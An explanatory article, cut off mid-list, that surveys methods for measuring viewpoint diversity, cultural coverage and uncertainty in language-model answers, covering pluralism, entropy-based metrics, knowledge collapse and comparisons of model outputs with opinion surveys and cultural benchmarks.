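# Measuring viewpoint diversity and cultural coverage in language-model outputs

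## Why factual accuracy does not settle opinions and open questions

Developers and researchers usually check a large language model's output for factual accuracy. But much of what models produce consists of opinions, recommendations and answers to questions with no single right answer, so viewpoint diversity and cultural coverage need their own measurements. Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions on contested questions that a model's answers represent. Cultural coverage is how much of a reference list or knowledge base about a culture appears in those answers.

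In the usual accuracy check, a program splits the text into claims. Each claim is a single statement, about the world or about what is good, that a reader can judge on its own. The program then looks for support for each claim in a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that are supported.

### Four kinds of statement

Checking factual accuracy works for questions with settled answers. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who directed the movie Spotlight?", which can be answered from any film database. Another of its examples, "What caused the dancing plague of 1518?", is also a factual question, but the surviving records do not establish what made crowds in Strasbourg dance for weeks. A request to name a philosopher who wrote about the good life has several valid answers, including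 Aristotle and al-Farabi, even though no evidence is missing. "What are the best card games for Android?" calls for a recommendation, and the answer depends on what the player enjoys.

A statement is intrinsically uncertain if the available evidence does not settle its truth, or if the question behind it allows several valid answers. Real questions often mix these two kinds of uncertainty with settled facts. Hogan and colleagues cite "Would building more nuclear power plants help the environment?" as a controversial question. A good answer to it includes a settled fact (how much carbon a running reactor emits), an open question (how waste will behave over thousands of years), and a judgment about which harms matter more.

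People also disagree about which questions are open. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar models' answers are, 86 people judged 100 user queries, with three people judging each query. At least two of the three thought several answers could be similarly valid for 89 of the queries, and one of the three thought so for each of the other 11.

A true answer can still leave out most of what people think or know. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, gives the example of a user who asks "What causes inflation?" and gets the reply "monetary policy". A fact-checker would find ample support for that reply, but it omits supply shocks, wage bargaining, government deficits and the schools of economics that consider these the main causes.

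Researchers describe the gap with two ratios:

precision = supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = reference facts that the answer contains ÷ all reference facts

If a reference list held five causes of inflation, a reply that gave only one of them would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured both for six mostly small models on three sets of long-form questions. On one set, GPT-4o-mini reached 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This holds for two of their sets, but on the third, half of the models scored higher on recall. Asking a model for more facts does not reliably improve recall. In a test on motor-racing data, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports that an instruction to state every supportable fact lowered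 average recall from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of five models improved.

To measure recall, someone must first list what a text should include. For a biography, Wikipedia can supply that list. For a contested question, the list has to include viewpoints, meaning positions that identifiable groups of people hold. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) therefore look for underrepresented viewpoints as well as missing facts.

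### How much of what people ask is not a plain fact

Hogan and colleagues sorted users' information needs into four categories and fourteen subcategories, and only five of the fourteen are facts.

| Category | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | popular, long-tail, dynamic, multi-hop, analytical | Which galaxy is closest to the Sunflower Galaxy? |
| Explanations | commonsense, causal, exploratory | How is boxing linked with early-onset dementia? |
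| Planning | instructive, recommendation, spatio-temporal | Which Winter Olympics events should I watch? |
| Advice | lifestyle, cultural, philosophical | Should I tip bartenders in Canada? |

Nine out of fourteen is somewhat of an overstatement. "How do snakes move?" is classed as an explanation but has a settled answer, and finding a Thai restaurant that is open until midnight is classed as planning but only requires looking up a fact. The classification is also conceptual and does not show how often each type of request occurs.

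For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 real queries by hand, trained classifiers on them, and ran the classifiers over more than 1.8 million English prompts from four collections gathered between 2023 and 2025. On average, 40% of user turns sought information, and 60% of those were "analytical", meaning that the answer requires comparison, prediction, instruction or judgment. (In the table above, "analytical" means a calculation over facts, such as counting the members of Congress under 50.) Analytical queries therefore made up roughly a quarter of all turns. Some of them asked for plain how-to advice, so the share of real opinion questions must be smaller. When Ceron and colleagues evaluated three current models, they ran their fact-checker only on the factoid queries.

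Fact-checking is least useful for the most personal questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts like "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?", where the answer depends on the asker's own values. Among 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories, the subjective personal questions included more requests over time for the model to make the judgment or decision itself. The donors underestimated how often they made such requests.

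### An audit of what counts as a fact

Benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which developers compare models, can also narrow what counts as knowledge. OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 with 4,326 short questions, each of which was to have "a single, indisputable answer". Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited all of them, along with 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. Their rubric has six dimensions, and an item gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each:

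- it presupposes a Western frame of reference
- English-language archives are needed to verify it
- it demands a single indisputable truth
- it credits individuals and ignores groups
- it leaves out the Global South or shows it through a colonial lens
- it excludes oral or community knowledge.

In SimpleQA, 24.0% of items required a single truth and 12.9% excluded oral knowledge. Nearly every item that excluded oral knowledge also required a single truth.

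These percentages are rough. OpenAI required one answer to every question, so 24.0% looks surprisingly low. A rule-based program did the first scoring, and Zahra and colleagues suspect that it was too lenient. In a sample of 52 items, two human raters agreed well on the single-truth dimension (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly well on oral knowledge (0.76), but only after they had discussed their disagreements. A language model that applied the full rubric to the same items matched the program's oral-knowledge scores only 25% of the time.

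The audit's individual cases are more convincing than its totals. One SimpleQA question is about the year the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The official date is true and easy to check, but it leaves out every history of the place from before incorporation. SimpleQA contains 117 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.70% of the benchmark, and Zahra and colleagues trace them to one contributor. In a simple tally of countries, these questions would count as attention to the Global South.

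If people's votes replace the answer key, the results depend on who votes, and the voters may not represent the wider population. English accounted for 76.3% of the sampled Arena conversations, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users worldwide use English.

### Three kinds of pluralism

When a question has no agreed correct answer, the standard for judging responses has to come from the people who disagree about it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The paper builds on this distinction to define three ways a model can be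 pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means that one answer sets out all the reasonable viewpoints on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer about nuclear power, for example, would include the arguments that it has low emissions, that it creates waste and risks accidents, and that it is expensive and slow to build. Somebody must decide where the window ends, and a window that is too wide produces false balance by presenting a fringe position as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has. OvertonScore is a later attempt to measure this kind of pluralism.

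Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, taken over many samples, match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of a country's adults favour new reactors, about 60 of 100 separate answers should favour them too. This is useful to a researcher who uses a model to try out a survey, but less useful to a person who asks once and gets one side. It also reproduces harmful majority opinions in proportion to their popularity. For many open questions, nobody has polled the population.

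Steerable pluralism means a model can, on request, answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as that of a utilitarian or a member of a particular religion. The developer has to choose which perspectives to allow, and broad labels encourage stereotyped answers.

A model cannot always satisfy all of these at once. If every answer lists every reasonable viewpoint, the answers hardly vary between samples, so there is no spread to compare with the population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey of the field, keeps the three kinds and adds that an evaluator must specify whether the reference judgments come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. This choice can determine the result, since the same hundred answers on nuclear power might match French opinion closely and Austrian opinion poorly.

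### Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

To measure the spread of a model's answers, a researcher puts the same question many times, sorts the answers into categories and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i, and the sum runs over all categories. Entropy, H, is zero when all answers fall in one category and grows as they spread evenly over more categories. Suppose a model answers ten times whether a city should ban cars from its centre. If five answers are for and five against, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. If nine are for and one against, H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats. Entropy depends heavily on how the answers are sorted into categories. Semantic entropy, for example, groups them by meaning instead of wording.

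Entropy measures spread and nothing else. Nine answers for the ban and one against give 0.33 nats, and so do one for and nine against. Nor is a high value always better: if 90% of residents want the ban, the even split misrepresents them. Comparing a model with a population therefore takes a measure of two distributions, and a common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

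P is the distribution of the model's answers, Q is the distribution of the population's, and M is the average of the two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ), grows as P departs from M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). It is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, for distributions with no category in common. If the population splits 9/1, the divergence is 0.10 for a model that splits 5/5 and 0.37 for a model that splits 1/9, although the second model's entropy equals the population's.

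Sorensen and colleagues used the square root of this quantity, the Jensen-Shannon distance, to test models that are now long outdated. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the distance from Americans' survey answers rose from 0.37 before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant to 0.53 after it. The distance also rose for most of the other models they tested.

The word "coverage" has three meanings in this literature. Sample coverage is the estimated share of a model's full output distribution that the collected sample already contains. Viewpoint coverage is the share of the viewpoints held by people that an answer represents. Cultural coverage, as above, concerns a reference list or knowledge base about a culture. Sample coverage can be high even when viewpoint coverage is very low, because if a model always gives the same opinion, a few samples show everything it will ever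 produce.

### Knowledge collapse

One partial answer about inflation does little harm, but Peterson is concerned about a whole society relying on such answers. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they believe to be available and useful.

The argument rests on a simulation in which knowledge is a bell-shaped distribution with long tails, with common ideas at the centre and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 individuals choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI-generated sample, or do nothing. The AI-generated samples all come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and individuals profit by moving it closer to the true distribution. They learn from earlier rounds which source has been more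 profitable, so they can seek out rare ideas again if neglect has made them valuable. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that current public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson reports that the 20% discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

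Peterson's model assumes that AI output is narrow, and its result depends on that assumption. When the output is cut off at two standard deviations instead of 0.75, the effect is minimal. Without generations, the tails still get thinner but the loss does not accumulate, and individuals who learn quickly can make up for a large discount. Peterson calls the distribution a metaphor. How worried to be therefore depends partly on how much of the range real models leave out, which can be measured.

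Peterson made a first attempt at measuring this narrowness by asking several models of the time which philosophers have written on human well-being. Across all responses, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and Avicenna, under his two names, 83 times. For the three models with complete figures, adding the word "diverse" to the question lowered the entropy of the names, while asking region by region raised it from between 4.0 and 4.6 nats to between 6.6 and 7.0. At least some of the narrowness therefore came from how the question was asked, and the models could produce much rarer names when asked about specific regions.

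*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models another route to collapse. It assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Good personalised advice from AI removes the reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge can shrink even while individual decisions improve. This happens only if people readily cut their effort and the advice is accurate enough. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects to popular summaries that present the collapse as mathematically guaranteed, because capable AI and a healthy stock of shared knowledge can coexist in the same equations under other values of those two parameters.

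## Uncertainty metrics and human disagreement

Developers already measure the spread of a model's answers, mostly to predict which answers are wrong. These uncertainty metrics need no reference list or survey, so they are easy to apply to open questions too. But on an open question, a model that lacks knowledge can get the same score as one that represents real disagreement among people. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the model, such as opinion polls.

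### Three ways to read uncertainty from a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and a low value suggests that the model is uncertain. Longer answers get lower probabilities, so researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens. A harder problem is that an answer's probability is split among its different wordings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as separate answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as synthetic survey respondents, also points out that in models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the first token often don't match the answer that the model then writes.

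Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. In the P(True) method, they show the model a list of its own sampled answers and ask whether the most probable one is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true".

The entropy of a model's answers is calculated from repeated samples. This requires neither access to the model's probabilities nor the model's assessment of its own uncertainty, but it takes more computation because the model must answer each question several times.

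### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy combines repeated sampling with a check on meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed.
2. A second language model checks whether the answers entail one another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
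3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

If the model's owner does not reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace them, and semantic entropy computed this way works about as well. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris have a semantic entropy of zero because they share one meaning, though counting each wording separately would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

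Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. The method misses errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time, because their semantic entropy is low.

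Semantic entropy was tested on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. The main score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). All the question sets had reference answers.

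The grouping step causes problems even with simple facts. When asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. A full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers formed two groups and the model looked uncertain. The problem is worse for opinions, which usually come with reasons and conditions. Ten answers in favour of banning cars from a city centre could fall into ten groups if each allows different exceptions. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into separate claims before measuring uncertainty.

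### What a high or low score can mean

Even with perfect grouping, a score on an open question has more than one explanation.

| | The model lacks knowledge or leaves out views | The model reflects the evidence or the range of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | It guesses at a drug's target | It names different accepted treatments for a disease |
| Low entropy | It repeats one side of a divided question | It names the capital of France |

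*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) provides an example of low entropy on a divided question. Given a survey question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, an Anthropic model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. If the rest went to democracy, the entropy is only 0.07 nats, close to that of a settled fact. Yet 41.2% of American, 48.67% of Turkish and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose the economy.

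### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's information, and filling them would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself and remains however much information the model has. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas, and some are more likely to be right than others.

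They define the two quantities with a reference distribution p\*, which gives the correct probability of each valid answer, and the model's own distribution p:

total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The entropy of the reference distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric part. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference and the model is the epistemic part.

A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 0.69 nats, whether both answers are equally valid or only one is right. If both are equally valid, the model matches the reference exactly, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69. If only one is right, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.69 and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

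When a question has exactly one correct answer, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot have put much of it on the correct answer. Low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, as long as the model is rarely both confident and wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove both results, which help explain why semantic entropy did well on trivia.

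They also prove that once several answers may be valid, no formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can separate the two parts. For any distribution p, the reference could equal p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero, or the only right answer could be the least likely one under p. With K possible answers, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/K, so in the second case the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K.

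Any separate estimate therefore needs extra information, and researchers have tried several sources:

- **Clarified questions.** If a question is vague, a program can rewrite it in several more precise versions and check how much of the spread disappears. This doesn't help when the question is clear and people still disagree.
- **Iterative prompting.** The researcher puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt and asks again. If the new answers depend strongly on the old ones, the method counts this as ignorance. It assumes that a model which knows a question has several answers will hold steady.
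- **Ensembles.** The researcher asks several different models and treats disagreement between them as epistemic. But three models could each be certain of a different answer while all three answers are equally valid. Their disagreement is then as high as it can be, although their average is exactly right.

### Tests on questions with several valid answers

To test the methods against a known reference distribution, Tomov and colleagues took two existing sets of questions with several answers and counted how often English Wikipedia links each answer to the question's subject. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so the reference distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, which has one answer per question.

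The table shows how well each method ranked questions by the model's true epistemic uncertainty. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ensembles combine the three model families.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
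| Highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting is designed for questions with several answers, but it did no better than the other methods. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods ranked the models' uncertainty in the wrong order.

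The Wikipedia counts are a reasonable reference for Disney princesses but a poor one for viewpoints, because using them assumes that whatever Wikipedia mentions most is most likely to be right. A model that names Aristotle dozens of times for each mention of Avicenna could then have no epistemic uncertainty. This choice of reference affects the scores in the table but not the impossibility proof.

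An earlier test by Yang and colleagues (2025), who created the original MAQA questions, had more favourable results. Entropy and response consistency still worked when questions had several answers, while stated confidence performed much worse. But they asked the model to list all the valid answers in one response, whereas Tomov and colleagues sampled one answer at a time. An item missing from a list is more direct evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge than a single valid answer is.

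*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous and uses that prediction to adjust the uncertainty score. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256 levels in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Using semantic entropy alone, the paper's error predictor estimated a 73.8% chance that the model's answer was wrong. With the adjustment, the estimate fell to 0.0%.

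The main score is 0 if a metric is no better than chance at picking which answers to withhold, and 1 if it is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.641 on TriviaQA and 0.421 on AmbigQA, where more questions are ambiguous. One version of the adjustment raised these scores to 0.759 and 0.513. The classifier was weak, giving the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% chance.

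The third dataset is closest to matters of opinion. It has yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", and for the contested ones it counts both yes and no as correct. All five models therefore scored 100% on those questions. This leaves no errors for a metric to predict, even if a model gives the same one-sided answer every time.

### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

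If correctness can't serve as the standard, evaluators can instead check whether models are uncertain where people disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) argues that methods built for objective tasks do not transfer directly to subjective ones, where much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

The evidence so far comes mostly from labelling tasks and is mixed. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the entropy of people's emotion labels for each text with the entropy of a model's labels. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24 for four general models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.47 for a smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

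*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines disagreement between 13 models, and between a single model's labels under 64 versions of the prompt. The models disagreed with each other substantially more on texts that divided human coders, and most models' labels also varied substantially more across prompts on those texts. Varying the model or the prompt may therefore help to find contested items, but it does not show whether the models split in the same proportions as people, or along the same lines.

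### Comparing models with opinion surveys

OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, uses multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options with the shares of respondents who chose them, for the whole US population and for demographic groups.

It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a population chose "strongly agree", a model that always chose "agree" would be closer to the population than one that always chose "strongly disagree". The Jensen-Shannon divergence would be the same for both models because it treats the options as unrelated categories.

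Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which extends the comparison to other countries. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution and a country's, averaged over all the questions. If the example above is treated as a two-way choice, the similarity would be about 0.62 with the United States and 0.35 with Russia.

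The one model tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how someone from Russia would answer, but not when the questions were simply asked in Russian. Even then, the prompt sometimes replaced one narrow distribution with another. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model at first chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. With Russia in the prompt, it chose that option 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time. Among actual Russians, about 31% called it unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable.

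Newer models still respond strongly to such framing. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the gap between the model's answer and the survey distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

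| Prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Question in the local language, with no country named | 0.341 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.336 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.313 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.270 |

For three of the four models, changing only the language moved the answers slightly away from those of the matching population. Naming a country helped most on religion, gender roles and work, but the models still did poorly on trust in institutions and on democracy.

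Wedgwood and colleagues compared one model answer per question and prompt with a whole population's distribution of answers, so the gap can't reach zero on any question that divides a country. With an even two-way split, it is 0.5 whichever side the model picks. The comparison shows how close a model's position is to a country's opinion, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would represent the minority.

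*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing averages with averages. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, are in 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

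The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their correlation with the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. The correlation was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking, possibly because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Prompts in local languages helped modestly.

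When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they are closer to the models' own inaccurate picture of American norms than to the norms Americans reported.

### Asking for the distribution directly

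A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to describe a wider one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared two ways of reproducing survey results with a model, which either gave a single answer for each simulated respondent or stated the whole distribution of answers. On the US General Social Survey, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with stated distributions. On the World Values Survey, it was 0.23 to 0.38 with single answers and about 0.04 with stated distributions.

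*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the same pattern for US polling questions. Stated distributions were closer to the human ones in 1,299 of 1,680 cases, or 77.3%. In many of the cases, the simulated individuals all gave the same answer.

Low entropy over sampled answers is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about minority opinions. It is better evidence about what users get, because a person who asks for advice receives one sampled answer rather than a distribution. Asking models to state a distribution has limits too. When Eriksson and colleagues asked directly for national averages, the models' answers still made societies look more similar than they are.

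A model's answers can be very stable from run to run and still differ from the population's, as *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found for security surveys. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that measuring distance one question at a time ignores correlations between answers. Simulated respondents could include the right shares of religious people and opponents of divorce, but assign the two traits to different people.

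### CCD-Bench

Surveys measure people's attitudes, but users often ask models what to do. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) presents 2,182 everyday dilemmas on topics such as family, work and education. Each has ten possible answers, one for each cultural cluster in the GLOBE project, a study of values and leadership that groups 62 societies into ten clusters. OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers from descriptions of the clusters, without naming any culture. Five reviewers and a meta-reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable within its cluster. Rahman and Salam then had 17 models choose one answer per dilemma and justify it, and balanced the order of the options.

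| Cluster | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

If choices were spread evenly, each cluster would get 10%. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The Nordic answer also ranked first in all seven topic areas. Models from the same developer made similar choices, but the developer's country made little difference.

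The models made similar choices, but the meaning of this pattern is less clear than the label "Western-centric" suggests. Answers for Sub-Saharan Africa ranked third, ahead of the Anglo ones. o3 wrote the one-sentence answer for each culture, and its Eastern European advice may simply have been less appealing. All the prompts were in English. Rahman and Salam compare the choices with an even split, which a population wouldn't necessarily produce. If people around the world also preferred the Nordic-style answers, the models' preference would match human opinion.

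CCD-Bench also shows why entropy is a poor measure of the quality of a single answer. Rahman and Salam counted a justification as pluralistic if it cited at least two of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions, such as collectivism or performance orientation. Command-r had the highest entropy, 3.28 bits out of a possible 3.32, but only 78.5% of its justifications were pluralistic. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 98.6% despite its strong preference for Nordic answers. Across the 17 models, the correlation between entropy and the share of pluralistic justifications was −0.22, which is too weak to establish a relationship. The entropy measures how a model's choices vary across 2,182 dilemmas, so a high value does not mean that a user with one dilemma would hear about several options.

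### The multiple-choice objection

Most of these comparisons make models choose from a list, but few users talk to models that way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. Of 12 earlier articles that used the test on language models, 10 forced the models to pick an option.

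Without that pressure, all ten models tested often failed to pick an option. Four never picked one, and the model that did so most often picked one for 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 responses that picked no option, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. An answer that sets out several reasonable viewpoints, as Overton pluralism requires, therefore counts as invalid on this test.

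Small changes in wording could also reverse a model's answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical prompts, GPT-3.5 gave such contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14.

Röttger and colleagues then asked these two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 reversed itself on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text, so the format seems to shift answers in one direction. The free-text answers also varied with the prompt, with GPT-3.5 taking both sides of 13 propositions and Mistral taking both sides of 10. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the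 situations that cause concern, varying the prompts widely, and limiting conclusions to the setting tested.

These models are old. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format for large studies. Its researchers collected millions of responses, which would have been impractical as free text, and they cite evidence that models lean in the same political direction across many questionnaires. Some findings from closed questions also hold when the format changes. When Eriksson and colleagues changed both the question and the rating scale, all four models still understated the differences between societies every time. A model's exact position on a political map changes much more easily with the format than findings like this do.

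Later studies have loosened the answer format in different ways. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put European survey questions to models without prescribing any form of answer. Some models refused certain questions, and several, notably the DeepSeek models, gave different answers to the same question on different calls. The main analysis uses each model's majority answer and only the questions that every model answered. This makes the models comparable but removes much of the variation relevant to studying viewpoint diversity.

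*IssueBench* (2025) follows the advice to test realistic uses. It combines 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, all taken from real conversations with models, into 2.49 million prompts. The paper defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to take one stance on an issue, and measures it in eight models. With thousands of templates per issue, a stance that appears only under one phrasing has little influence on the result.

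Researchers still have to turn free text into numbers. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 label each response as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones in at least 99% of a sample. Those responses were easy to label because the prompts required a clear stance. A label of "neither" does not show which arguments a balanced answer contains.

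## Counting the distinct claims a model makes

Researchers can split a model's answers into claims, group claims with the same meaning, and count the groups, rather than label each whole answer by its stance. This count measures epistemic diversity, the variety of claims, or of valid answers, that a model gives its users. The method needs no opinion poll or list of viewpoints, so researchers can apply it to almost any topic.

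*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted claims in this way for 27 models and 155 topics, to find out whether models are becoming narrow enough to cause knowledge collapse. Versions before the August 2026 revision were titled *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*.

### From prompts to groups of claims

The pipeline has three steps:

1. The researchers took writing requests from *IssueBench*, such as "write me an essay about" a topic. They dropped those that asked for fiction, outlines or lists of references and drew 200 at random from the 479 that were left. Every model answered all 200 for every topic.
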